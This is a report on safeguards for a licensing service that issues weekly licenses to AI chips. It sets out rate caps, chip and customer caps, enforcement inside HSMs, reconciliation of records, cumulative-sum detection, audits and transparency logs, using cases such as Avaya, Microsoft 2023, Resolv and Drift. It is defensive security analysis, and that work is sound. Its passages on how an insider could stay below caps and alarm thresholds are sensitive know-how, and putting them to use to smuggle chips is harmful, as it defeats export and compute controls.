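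(*R* − *d*)*T* + *B*.

If false requests can push lawful ones aside, the limit rises to *RT* + *B*.

The example fleet needs about 5,950 licenses an hour. A cap of 8,000 leaves 2,050 unused, so an insider could get about 49,000 false licenses in a day, plus any burst allowance. If the insider blocked every lawful request, they could get 192,000. Owners might not complain immediately, because the example policy lets them renew when a chip still has two days left on its license. The first sign of trouble would be a growing queue of requests.

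The total number of false licenses grows for as long as the misuse lasts, but the number of smuggled chips they can keep running levels off because each chip needs a new license every week. With 2,050 spare licenses an hour and 168 hours in a week, the insider could keep about 344,000 unapproved chips running indefinitely. Let's Encrypt Community's *New Orders per Account rate limit reasoning* applies the same calculation to web certificates. If customers renew every 60 days, 300 orders every three hours can sustain 144,000 certificates.

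The weekly batch limit wouldn't help much against an insider working at this pace. The batch would run out after five and a half days, and lawful renewals would then start to fail. By that time, about 269,000 of the licenses would be false. A cap of 6,250 an hour fits the batch better, because it adds up to 1,050,000 over a week. It would allow only about 7,100 false licenses a day, or 50,000 unapproved chips in the long run.

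Ordinary variation wouldn't often push renewals above that lower cap. If a million owners' renewals arrived at random times, the hourly total would rarely differ from its average by more than about 230, and a small burst allowance would cover the exceptions. But real renewals bunch together, because a company that switches on 10,000 chips on a Tuesday will want to renew all of them on later Tuesdays.

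Neither cap would stop a patient insider, since 10,000 smuggled chips need only 60 licenses an hour.

### Caps for each customer and chip

The service could set much tighter caps if it counted licenses separately for each chip, as the device IDs in Petrie's 2024 design would allow. If it signs only one seven-day license a week for each registered chip, an insider who can't change the chip registry can't get a license for an unregistered smuggled chip, even if the service-wide cap is high. The insider could at most renew a registered chip's license early or take the license meant for that chip.

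Let's Encrypt exempts a renewal from every rate limit if it names the certificate it replaces and no earlier renewal has named the same one. The limit of one replacement would adapt well to chip licensing, where each license could have only one successor. A regulator shouldn't copy the exemption, however, because smugglers need renewals more than anything else.

Chip caps are harder to apply to Petrie's 2025 design because its random numbers don't identify the chip, and chips that restart need more than one set of licenses a week. If the service allowed three extra sets per chip, the owner of 500 chips could claim that all of them had restarted three times and use the extra sets to run 1,500 smuggled chips. To prevent this, the service would need attestations showing which chips had restarted. The cap should also count chips rather than signatures.

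A customer cap provides a second limit when a chip's identity is in doubt. The average company in the example fleet has 500 chips. If its cap were 525 licenses a week, someone filing false requests in its name could get at most 25 extra licenses a week while its own renewals continued. The extra capacity across all 2,000 companies is still 50,000 licenses a week, but an insider would have to file false requests in every company's name to use all of it. Separate customer caps also stop an insider from using one company's account to exhaust everyone else's supply.

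All of these caps depend on the registry. A clerk who registered 10,000 smuggled chips would raise the number of licenses permitted each week by 10,000, and the service could issue them without exceeding any chip or customer cap. The caps would also not affect the 500 chips that smugglers took from the Ohio company, because those chips were properly registered before they disappeared.

A service-wide cap has the same weakness if it rises automatically with the size of the registry. Cosmos, a project that makes software for linking blockchains, describes a comparable cap on transfers, set as a percentage of a token's total supply. For chips, a fixed number would be safer, because enough false entries would eventually push demand up to the cap, and somebody would have to justify raising it.

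### What existing caps protect against

Let's Encrypt shows that an automated issuer can combine customer limits with an enormous volume. It issues ten million certificates on some days, according to ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), published by the nonprofit that runs it. That is 70 times the example fleet's daily total. Its main limits on new certificates are token buckets of very different sizes:

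| Limit applies to | Most it allows at once | Refill |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 300 orders | One every 36 seconds |
| One registered domain, such as example.com | 50 certificates | One every 202 minutes |
| One exact set of names | 5 certificates | One every 34 hours |

Let's Encrypt says its limits exist to share the service fairly. It set the lowest one to keep faulty software from rapidly using up the other limits, for example by requesting the same certificate repeatedly. The limits apply to customers, not to the authority's total output, and they aren't designed to stop an employee who can reach the signing system by another route.

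Bank payment limits address different risks. Nacha writes the rules for the ACH network, which carries payroll deposits and many other US bank transfers. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) notes that banks must set exposure limits for the companies that send payments through them. *Establishing, Implementing, Reviewing ACH Exposure Limits*, from the payments association EPCOR, tells banks to have their lending and payments staff discuss at least once a year whether each company's finances have changed. The main concern is evidently that a customer won't be able to cover its payments.

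FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, limits the size of each payment. The maximum rose from $1 million to $10 million on November 12, 2025, and banks can choose a lower figure, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025). A size limit is more like the seven-day maximum on a chip license than a rate cap. But banks can also limit the total value and frequency of payments by type of customer. PaymentsJournal's *FedNow to Raise Transaction Limit, Offer New Risk Features* gives the example of a lower total for new account holders. A chip regulator could sensibly do the same for companies that registered only a few weeks earlier.

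The closest precedent for a security cap comes from Wormhole, a bridge that moves assets between blockchains. Its Governor software limits the dollar value that can leave each blockchain in 24 hours and delays any excess. Transfers above a set size are always delayed 24 hours and don't count toward the daily limit, according to Wormhole's white paper *Governor*. The limit for the Solana blockchain is $20 million a day, and the threshold for a large transfer is $1 million, according to the release notes for version 2.56.2 of Wormhole's software.

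Wormhole's *Security at the core* says that the Governor is meant to slow the damage from flaws in blockchains or in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move the assets. Wormhole also pays outside researchers who report such flaws. Immunefi, which hosts the reward program, says that because the Governor limits losses, rewards for the worst flaws in the token bridge can't exceed 10% of what a thief could extract in 24 hours.

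The cap has often delayed lawful users. Wormhole (2024) reported that several blockchains were frequently close to their limits, partly because traders were moving the same assets back and forth. In Wormhole's online discussion *Proposal to increase Governor limits for Sei Blockchain*, one participant counted 1,717 transfers worth $7.1 million waiting to leave a blockchain with a daily limit of $1 million. The proposal was to raise the limit fivefold.

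Wormhole later found a way to relieve the congestion without raising limits. For selected stablecoins (cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steady value), the Governor now subtracts money coming in from money going out, so traders who move the same sum both ways no longer use up the limit. A licensing service could similarly return a token when a chip proves that a restart wiped out its previous license, because the replacement doesn't increase the number of chips running.

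### When a whole site restarts

Suppose a site with 100,000 chips loses power, under a design in which losing power resets a chip's allowance to zero. The other 900,000 chips in the example fleet continue to renew at about 5,360 an hour. A cap of 8,000 licenses an hour leaves 2,640 an hour for the site, so restarting all of its chips takes about 38 hours, and the average chip waits 19 hours. If each chip earned $2 an hour, the owner would lose about $3.8 million on top of the cost of the power cut.

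A higher cap shortens the wait but gives an insider more room:

| Cap per hour | False licenses possible in a day | Unapproved chips it could keep running | Time to restart the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 7,100 | 50,000 | 112 hours |
| 8,000 | 49,000 | 344,000 | 38 hours |
| 12,000 | 145,000 | 1,016,000 | 15 hours |

These figures assume no burst allowance and no separate caps for customers or chips.

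One solution is to approve a burst allowance in advance and reserve it for the chips listed at that site, so that the site can restart without waiting for the cap. Two people could approve the allowance when they approved the site, and it could refill over about a month. An insider who wanted to use it for smuggled chips would first have to pass them off as chips from that site. A service-wide bucket of 100,000 tokens would also let the site restart without waiting, but it would be much less safe. An insider could use those tokens on any day of the year, which would raise the possible number of false licenses in the first day from 49,000 to 149,000.

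The signing hardware also has to be fast enough. With 1,000 security blocks per chip, the site would need 100 million signatures, which would take 28 hours at 1,000 a second.

Spreading out renewals prevents the surge from returning, although it doesn't speed up the restart. If 100,000 chips received seven-day licenses in the same hour, their owner would need to renew them all at once the following week. The service could instead give the first licenses random lengths between one and seven days, which would reduce the site's next renewals to about 700 an hour.

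Certificate authorities can already influence when certificates are renewed. Let's Encrypt uses a standard called ACME Renewal Information, under which customers' software regularly checks the authority's suggested renewal time. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, conceived the standard after a technical error in January 2022 forced Let's Encrypt to revoke about two million certificates. It wanted a way to get customers to replace certificates early. If license renewals were spread evenly, a chip regulator could keep the ordinary cap close to average demand.

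Petrie recommends multi-day licenses to cover network failures, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as a backup. Longer licenses don't help after a power cut, because the chip loses its allowance however long the license had left.

Fourteen-day licenses would halve ordinary demand for licenses. If the cap stayed at 8,000 licenses an hour, the site would take 19 hours to restart, but an insider could keep nearly 1.7 million unapproved chips running. Halving the cap as well would limit that number to 344,000, but the restart would take 76 hours.

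Short licenses work better as long as the cap counts licensed time instead of licenses. A cap of 8,000 seven-day licenses an hour is equivalent to 56,000 chip-days an hour, where a chip-day is permission for one chip to run for a day. The other 900,000 chips use 37,500 of these, leaving 18,500. If the service gave the site's chips one-day licenses, all 100,000 could be running in about five and a half hours. They could then move gradually back to weekly licenses. The cap could still support 344,000 unapproved chips. However, the site would temporarily need more signatures, and under the 2024 design each extra license might use up one of the chip's scarce fuses.

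The 2024 design offers another solution, because its chips can store licenses. If each chip kept a spare two-day license, it could restart immediately and keep running through the 38-hour wait. But the spare would also let a stolen chip run two days longer. Chips of the 2025 type can't keep spares, because nobody can sign their licenses in advance.

### Where to enforce the cap

A cap is useless if the people it is meant to restrain can turn it off or bypass it. The March 2026 theft from Resolv, a company that issued a digital dollar called USR, shows how this can happen. One of Resolv's systems approved new tokens by signing with a single key kept in Amazon's cloud. The smart contract that created the tokens set no limit on how many could be made, according to The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens*. Attackers who gained use of the key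 created 80 million unbacked tokens and stole about $25 million.

Halborn's *Explained* (2026) describes a case that took just two large requests, of roughly 50 million and 30 million tokens, so a cap on the number of requests would have made little difference. A chip licensing cap that counted a 700-day license as one license would have the same weakness, which is another reason to count licensed time rather than the number of licenses.

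Access controls blocked the attackers' first attempts to reach the key, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv's $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack*, which summarizes Resolv's own report. The attackers then found an administrative role that could change the rules on who was allowed to use the key. Check Point Research's *How an Attacker Drained $50M from a DeFi Protocol Through Role Escalation* describes a similar theft. An attacker with an administrator's key granted themselves the right to withdraw money, and took about $50 million in one transaction because there was no withdrawal limit.

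If a chip regulator enforced its cap only in the software that receives requests, an administrator could avoid it by sending requests straight to the HSM. The cap therefore belongs inside the HSM or in a signing program that the HSM won't obey unless two people have approved it. Even there, an administrator might have several ways to get extra tokens:

- Restoring an old backup of the program could bring back tokens that it had already spent.
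- Running a second copy of the program could double the cap.
- Setting the clock forward would refill the bucket, and the administrator could do this repeatedly.

The HSM should therefore keep the count itself and get the time from a source that no single administrator controls.

The counters in Thales' commercial HSMs limit a key's total uses, not its uses per hour. A regulator could turn one into a crude rate cap by raising the maximum by 150,000 every day instead of by 1,050,000 every week. Two people could sign seven daily tickets in one sitting, if the HSM refused any ticket before its date. An insider could still use a whole day's signatures at once, so the signing program would need an hourly cap too.

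Wormhole spreads enforcement over 19 companies, called Guardians, which check transfers, and 13 of them must sign before a transfer goes through. Wormhole's *Core Security Assumptions* says that Guardians may sign only transfers that comply with the Governor. Each Guardian applies the Governor's limits on its own machines, so an administrator who raised them at one company would have no effect. Several chip regulators could protect a cap in the same way if each kept its own count of licenses and all of them had to sign.

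A cap also has to cover every route to a valid license. After thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Drift in April 2026, the Governor held two of their transfers, of about 59 bitcoin-backed tokens and 558 ether-backed ones. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) gave late July as the expected end of the delay. But these transfers were a small part of the loss, as the thieves had moved $232 million across a different company's bridge in six hours. In chip licensing, a backup issuing site or a spare signing key could become the uncapped route, so licenses from every site and key should count toward the same cap.

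### Raising and lowering the cap

Two people should have to approve any increase in the cap, because nobody can take back licenses the service signs before someone discovers a mistake. A theft from the exchange Drift suggests that two approvals are not enough. The thieves needed approvals from only two of the five members of Drift's security council, and had obtained them signed in advance. These approvals could remain valid indefinitely. On March 27, Drift had removed the waiting period for administrative changes. Five days later, the thieves raised the exchange's withdrawal limits to about $500 trillion and took $285 million in 12 minutes, according to Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* (2026). Drift later put the loss at $295 million.

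Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against such losses, argues that a delay of 24 to 48 hours would have given Drift a chance to detect the attack. Drift has since said it will add delays and alerts for sensitive changes. A chip regulator could require a day's wait after the second approval and notify every approver when the wait starts. Each approval should state the exact new cap and expire within a few days if unused. The signing program could also have a fixed maximum that no ordinary change can exceed.

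The wait would be frustrating during a surge in demand, but many surges pass. One weekend in January 2025, Wormhole's Guardians discussed an urgent proposal to temporarily double the limits for Ethereum and Solana. They didn't adopt it, and the extra traffic was very short-lived, according to Wormhole (2025). Burst allowances for particular sites would also make urgent increases to the cap less common, though the regulator would still need a procedure for lifting it in an emergency.

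Temporary increases need an end date, or people may forget to reverse them. EPCOR advises banks to record both temporary and permanent changes to a customer's limit and to track them for the annual review. A licensing service could also restore the old cap automatically.

One person should be able to lower the cap, since waiting for a second could give an insider hours of extra licenses. Wormhole similarly requires 13 Guardians to release a transfer, but seven can hold it up by not signing. However, a dishonest employee could lower the cap to zero and eventually stop every chip, so a cut made by one person could expire after 24 hours unless a second person confirmed it. If owners renewed with two days left on their licenses, and the service handled the waiting requests in order once the cut expired, no chip would stop for lack of a renewal, although chips that had lost power would have to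 wait.

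## Checks that detect misuse of the issuing service

An insider who stays within the batch limit and the rate cap can still get false licenses, so the regulator needs ways to find those licenses afterward. Even late detection is useful, because smuggled chips need their licenses renewed every week.

The most reliable checks compare records that should agree exactly. Statistical tests can detect some misuse even when the records agree, but they also raise false alarms.

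### Comparing records that should agree

Each license leaves traces in several places. The HSM's counter goes up by one, the issuance log gains an entry, and the owner keeps a copy of the request. The chip can later report in an attestation which licenses it has used. Petrie proposed such attestations to prevent stockpiling, but they would also let the regulator compare the licenses it signed with the licenses that chips used.

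Reconciliation might turn up these differences in one invented week for the example fleet:

| Records compared | Difference | Innocent explanation | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM counters and issuance log | 1,042,500 signatures but 1,042,380 log entries | Staff tested an HSM | Someone signed 120 licenses without logging them |
| Issuance log and owners' requests | 30 licenses that no owner requested | An owner lost some records | A support employee filed false requests |
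| Issuance log and chip registry | 12 licenses for retired chips | A clerk recorded the retirement late | Someone is still running the chips |
| Issuance log and attestations | 200 licenses that chips haven't used | The chips are being repaired | An owner is stockpiling |
| Attestations and issuance log | 4 used licenses that aren't in the log | The log software failed | Someone has stolen the signing key |

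Staff should explain every difference, however small. If they ignored differences below 0.1% of the weekly total, an insider could keep about 1,000 smuggled chips running without anyone looking into it.

Software can run other exact checks on the issuance log within minutes. It can flag a second license for the same chip in one week, a license for a company that has lost its eligibility, or a request filed through the account of an employee who has left. It can also flag accounts that become active again after months without use.

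Attestations could also expose owners who falsely report restarts to get licenses for smuggled chips of the 2025 type. If the service signed three sets of licenses for a chip whose attestation shows it received only one, the other two sets probably went elsewhere.

These comparisons work only if different people control the two records. If one engineer maintained both the signing program and the software that reads the HSM's counter, they could make the totals match. Owners should digitally sign their requests so that a support employee can't invent them. If the chip manufacturer distributed the finished licenses, its delivery records would provide another independent count.

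The 500 chips smuggled from the Ohio company would pass most of these checks, because they are properly registered and could produce genuine attestations abroad. The regulator could send each owner a weekly list of its chips that received licenses, and an honest company would notice that it no longer had 500 of them. But if the company's own managers had sold the chips, they would falsely confirm the list.

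### Which checks would have caught Pearce

The Avaya fraud is a useful test because Pearce could both create licenses and alter records. These answers are inferences from the U.S. Department of Justice's description of the case, which doesn't cover the checks Avaya ran.

| Check | Would it have raised an alarm? | Could Pearce have disabled it? |
|---|---|---|
| License keys against payments | Almost certainly, since Avaya wasn't paid for the stolen keys | Only if he could also edit the payment records |
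| Staff accounts against the payroll | Yes, because he used former employees' accounts | Not if the list of current staff came from payroll |
| Customers against authorized resellers | Yes for keys recorded under Hines's name, but not for those under an alias | Yes, by changing the customer's details |
| Largest users of the system | Probably, because Hines was among the largest in the world | Partly, by spreading the keys over several accounts |
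| Duplicate memory card numbers | Probably not, if each key had its own card | He had no need to |
| Signatures against logged licenses | Not if the system logged his keys normally | He had no need to |

The two strongest checks use records kept by the finance and personnel departments, which a system administrator in customer service would be less likely to control. If Avaya had compared its license accounts only with its account database, Pearce could have edited the evidence.

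Chip licensing might have no payments to compare. If so, a regulator could charge a small fee for each license and have a separate finance office collect it. Owners would then get an invoice, which they are more likely to read than a security report. Smugglers would willingly pay the fee, but if an employee filed requests in the Ohio company's name, that company would be billed for chips it didn't have.

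### Licenses that the issuer never made

In May and June 2023, hackers read email at 22 organizations by using login tokens that Microsoft hadn't issued. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) linked the hackers to China. Like a chip license, a login token is a signed message that a computer accepts as permission. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021.

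The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had written its own alert rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to detect unusual access to mailboxes. Analysts investigated the rule's alerts in June, although they could have reflected normal activity and the rule had raised false alarms before, and contacted Microsoft on June 16. The rule depended on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license, which few if any of the other victims had.

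Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen employees' credentials or taken over their devices. It took ten days to realize that the hackers were making their own tokens. Nine months later, it still couldn't explain how they had obtained the key, and it lacked the logs to find out.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies record each token in a database when they issue it and check the database whenever someone uses a token. Google already relied on this method as much as possible. The board also described an easier check, which is to include in each token proprietary data that a forger might leave out. A token without the data is forged, but a token with it could also be forged, because a forger could learn to copy the data.

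A chip that works offline can't check a license against a database before accepting it. The regulator could instead check the license IDs in each attestation against the issuance log later. The regulator could also calculate the last few digits of each license ID from a second secret, so that a thief with only the signing key would probably get them wrong.

Both methods would help against a stolen key, but neither would catch an employee like Pearce, whose licenses came from the genuine service.

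Retiring keys makes forgery easier to recognize. After Microsoft revoked the 2016 key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so investigators could treat every new use as hostile. A regulator that changed its working key each week could look for new licenses signed with an old key.

### Finding small, persistent excesses

A simple test is enough to detect a large, sudden theft. An insider who used all the spare capacity under a cap of 8,000 licenses an hour would raise the example fleet's daily total from 143,000 to 192,000. Microsoft's fraud team noticed Kvashuk's gift card theft through a similar jump in spending.

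Slow theft is much harder to detect from the total number of licenses issued. Fifty smuggled chips would add 50 licenses to a weekly total of a million, while random variation alone could move that total by about 1,000. The regulator has a better chance of detecting the theft if it examines each company's licenses separately.

One method is to compare requests from similar companies, such as those with about the same number of the same kind of chips. This can expose a customer whose requests have been false from the beginning, even though there is no honest history to compare them with. It works poorly when an insider spreads false requests across many companies.

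For a company with an honest history, a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is more sensitive. It adds up small excesses that would each look normal alone, and factories have used it for quality control since the 1950s. Each week the regulator calculates

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is the week's count, *m* is the usual count and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum *S* starts at zero and can't go below it. The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a chosen limit, *h*.

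Suppose a company has 260 chips of the 2025 type, and each restarts about four times a year. The company would report about 20 restarts a week and get a new set of licenses for each. An insider adds six false restarts a week to supply six smuggled chips. With *m* = 20, *k* = 3 and *h* = 20, the test might run like this:

| Week | Restarts reported | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 5 |
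| 3 | 25 | 7 |
| 4 | 29 | 13 |
| 5 | 23 | 13 |
| 6 | 28 | 18 |
| 7 | 26 | 21 (alarm) |

No single week stands out, but the sum passes 20 in week seven. If restarts are independent, the test would take about that long on average to detect six extra restarts a week. A simpler rule that raised an alarm at 36 restarts in one week would produce a similar number of false alarms but take about six months to detect the same increase. Run on 2,000 companies like this one, either test would raise one or two false alarms a week.

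Real restarts aren't independent, because a power cut can restart a whole site at once. Staff would have to leave out restarts caused by confirmed power cuts, or the test would raise far more false alarms.

An insider who knew the alarm thresholds could stay below them. Adding two restarts a week at each of 20 companies would supply 40 smuggled chips and cause only about one extra alarm a month. Doing the same at all 2,000 companies would be riskier, because the weekly number of alarms would rise from one or two to about 25.

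The insider might also try to change what the test treats as normal. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, warns that attackers can gradually teach a self-learning system to accept their activity. If software recalculated *m* from recent weeks, the insider could start with one false restart and slowly add more. The regulator could avoid this by requiring two people to approve any change to *m*.

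### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 50 of the example fleet's million weekly licenses are false, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the honest ones. Even with these low error rates, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a week alongside about 50 real ones, so under 5% of its alarms would be real.

The general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is

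share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of licenses that are false, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Here *p* is 0.00005, *d* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.001, which gives 4.7%. Catching every false license would raise the result only to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per week | Share of alarms that are real |
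|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 83% |

Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins. In his example, a small office network produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from two break-ins. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected security staff to start ignoring the alarms if most were false, even if they had time to investigate them all. He based this on studies of power plants and other industrial settings, because nobody had run similar studies in computer security.

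The list is useful even if only 5% of its alarms are real. An investigator would need to check about 21 flagged licenses to find a false license, compared with 20,000 licenses chosen at random. If each investigation took an hour, checking the whole list would take about 1,050 hours a week, the work of 26 full-time employees.

The regulator could shorten the list considerably by investigating only chips flagged two weeks in a row, since smuggled chips need licenses every week. If false alarms occurred at random among legitimate chips, only about one legitimate chip would remain on the list, along with 49 of the 50 smuggled ones. In practice, a legitimate chip with an unusual schedule might be flagged every week, but staff could investigate it once and record the reason.

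Published tests of insider-detection software can make it look more useful than it would be here. In 2000, Axelsson reviewed reported results for intrusion detectors and concluded that the false alarm rates of at least some types were far too high. Companies seldom release their logs, so researchers who study insiders have few real crimes to test on and often use simulated employees instead.

One version of a widely used dataset from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 simulated employees. If a detector caught 99% of malicious insiders and wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest employees, nearly 99% of its alarms on that data would be real. With one malicious insider among 2,000 employees, only a third of its alarms would be real. Simulated employees may also behave more predictably than real ones, which would make the planted crimes easier to find.

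Language models could examine evidence that statistical tests don't use, such as the written reasons in support requests. Rare events would cause the same problem for them, and an insider who writes the requests can make them sound convincing. Before relying on any detector, the regulator should use its own records to test the detector, with planted misuse about as rare as the regulator expects real misuse to be.

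### Random audits

Random audits don't depend on guessing what misuse looks like. If *D* of *N* licenses are false and auditors examine *n* chosen at random, the chance that they pick no false ones is about

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*.

If 1,000 in a million licenses are false, auditors need to sample about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one false license. If only 50 are false, they need to sample about 58,000. If a proper check took an hour, the larger sample would take 28 people a year.

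The auditors could do better by choosing the sample carefully. If all 50 smuggled chips belonged to a sham company that owned nothing else, a sample of one chip from each of the fleet's 2,000 companies would be certain to include one of them. This wouldn't help if the smuggled chips were spread thinly among large, honest companies. Auditors could also sample from the detector's list of alarms. If the detector were as accurate as assumed, a sample of about 60 would have a 95% chance of including a false license.

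The CA/Browser Forum requires each web certificate authority to audit a random sample of at least 3% of its own certificates at least once a quarter. It also recommends that software retest the sample for technical errors, independently of any earlier test.

For the example fleet, 3% would be 390,000 licenses a quarter. If 50 smuggled chips had run throughout the quarter, the sample would contain about 20 of their 650 licenses. But if the auditors only compared each license with the chip registry, they could pass all 20, because the registry entries might be false. Inspecting a few thousand chips in person would be more useful than superficially checking 3% of licenses.

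Petrie suggests random inspections, after which the regulator could stop renewing the licenses of any missing chips. Inspectors should choose the device IDs themselves and give the owner little notice. They should also have each chip produce a fresh attestation in their presence, since a smuggler could easily copy a label.

### Logs that reveal changes

All of these checks depend on records that an insider can't secretly edit. Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates in public logs, shows how to protect such records. Its designers wanted to expose fraudulent certificates after attackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011 and used its keys to issue hundreds of them.

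Each log calculates a digest of every certificate, combines the digests in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one digest represents the whole log. The log's operator regularly signs this final digest. If somebody altered or deleted an old entry, the final digest would no longer match the signed one. Anyone can check that an entry is in a log of a million entries by using about 20 other digests, without downloading the rest of the log.

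The method reveals changes only if people compare what they have seen. A dishonest operator could show most users a version of the log with the false entries and show auditors a version without them. Each version would be consistent on its own, so proofs of this kind have limited value when observers see different versions (*Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, 2017). The regulator, owners and auditors of a chip licensing system would therefore need to exchange the signed digests.

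Logging also has to be compulsory, or an insider could leave false licenses out of the logs. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from at least two logs to record it. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of such systems, using different logs makes it harder for a certificate authority to conspire with a log operator. Petrie's chips don't check for such promises. A regulator could add the check to new chips, or have the HSM sign a license only after two outside logs have accepted it.

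A fully public log of chip licenses could reveal how much computing power each company had and when the company used it. The regulator could instead publish only the signed digests, show owners their own entries, and give approved auditors access to the full log.

### When monitors miss what is in the log

Recording a false certificate helps only if someone notices it. Certificate Transparency relies on monitors to search the logs for certificates that a website's owner didn't request. *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested five monitoring services with about three million certificates for 6,000 websites. None could guarantee complete results, and for some websites even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete.

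*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes software that compares the results of several certificate monitors. Sun and colleagues used it in a 52-day trial and follow-up experiments, and found 14 potential flaws in six services. The monitors' results omitted between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates in these experiments. One service treated capital and small letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate from it by writing the website's name with a few capitals.

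Chip owners could do their own monitoring more easily than website owners. Li and colleagues estimated that a website owner would have needed to process at least 28 gigabytes of new records a day in 2018. The example fleet's log would grow by less than one gigabyte a day even if its entries were as large as certificates, and each owner would need only a small part of it. Exact device IDs are also easier to search for than website names, which can include subdomains and wildcards.

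A company that monitors certificates for others can still overlook its own alerts. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public DNS service. Fina said it had made them for internal testing. All 12 were in public logs, but Cloudflare missed them, even though it runs both a log and a monitoring service that warns customers about unauthorized certificates.

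Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why the company missed the certificates. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates for IP addresses, it didn't filter alerts well enough for staff to keep up, and the company hadn't turned alerts on for all its domains because there were so many. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

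Outsiders discovered the problem, but Cloudflare mishandled the first two reports it received through its official reporting program. Its staff responded on September 3, 2025, after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list. Three were still valid that day. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most DNS software doesn't require certificates to be logged and Fina could have left these out of the logs.

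*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyzes a system of receipts that would let a website owner test whether a paid monitor had failed to raise an alarm about a false certificate. Monitors could also use the test to check each other. A chip regulator could require similar receipts from its auditors, so that none could later deny having seen a suspicious license.

### Who should hold the logs and receive the alarms

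The people who run the issuing service shouldn't hold the only copy of its logs. An outside auditor and at least one other independent organization should receive each entry as the service creates it. The personnel office should supply the list of current employees directly to the auditor, so that no system administrator can add a former colleague.

The regulator also has to keep the logs long enough to investigate. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends recording all access to signing keys and keeping those records until at least two years after a key expires. Some valuable logs might need to last ten years or more. Pearce hid his fraud for many years, so a chip regulator should keep its issuance log for the longer period. The log would be cheap to store.

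Owners should get their records for free, as the board recommends for cloud customers. But few organizations studied the log that the State Department used, and smaller ones would have struggled to analyze it. A short weekly list of chips, with new or unexpected ones at the top, would be more useful to most owners than a large file of raw data.

The CA/Browser Forum's network security rules provide a starting point for alarms. Certificate authorities must send warnings to authorized staff through more than one channel, and those staff must begin to respond within 24 hours. Certificate authorities must also monitor the integrity of their logging, either continuously with software or by human review at least every 31 days. Continuous monitoring would be much better for chips, because a smuggled chip could receive four or five weekly licenses between monthly reviews.

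These rules are weak at catching insiders because the alerts go to the authority's own staff, one of whom may be the culprit. A chip regulator should send every alarm to an outside auditor at the same time as its own staff. Turning off an alarm or changing its threshold should need approval from two people, one of them outside the team that the alarm monitors. The auditor should also receive reports from the public, since an employee could otherwise discard a warning about their own fraud.

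The auditor should regularly test the whole arrangement by planting false requests without telling the licensing staff. The requests could use the device IDs of chips in the auditor's storage room, so no smuggler could benefit from the licenses. If nobody noticed within a week or two, the auditor could find out whether the checks had missed the requests or someone had ignored the alarm.

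## Stopping, restarting and emergency issuance

When an alarm goes off, the regulator usually has to act before it knows who is misusing the issuing service. It can hold one customer's requests, freeze a batch or stop the whole service. In the example fleet of one million chips, a hold on an average customer affects 500 chips. If the regulator splits each weekly approval into 20 batches, freezing one batch affects 50,000 chips.

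The choice between a hold on one company and a full stop should depend on the evidence. Thirty licenses that nobody at the Ohio company requested justify a hold on that company. If the hardware security module has signed 120 licenses that aren't in the issuance log, a full stop makes more sense because nobody knows which chips got them. A full stop can't help against a thief who has copied the signing key, because the thief can sign licenses without the service.

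### How long a stop can last

None of these measures switches off a chip, because each chip keeps running until its license ends. If the service issues seven-day licenses evenly and owners renew at the last moment, a full stop leaves another seventh of the fleet dark, or without a license, each day. The example policy lets owners renew with two days left, which postpones the effect by two days:

| Length of a full stop | Dark chips if owners renew at the last moment | Dark chips if owners renew two days early |
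|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 60,000 | 0 |
| 2 days | 286,000 | 0 |
| 3.5 days | 500,000 | 214,000 |
| 7 days | 1,000,000 | 714,000 |
| 9 days | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The losses accelerate because chips that shut down early stay off while others shut down too. With last-minute renewal, the fleet loses (*t*²/14) million days of chip time in a stop of *t* days, up to seven. If a chip earns $2 an hour, a one-day stop costs about $3.4 million and a stop of three and a half days costs about $42 million.

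Early renewal helps smugglers just as much. A false license normally lasts up to seven days, but a smuggled chip that has just renewed early can keep running for nine days.

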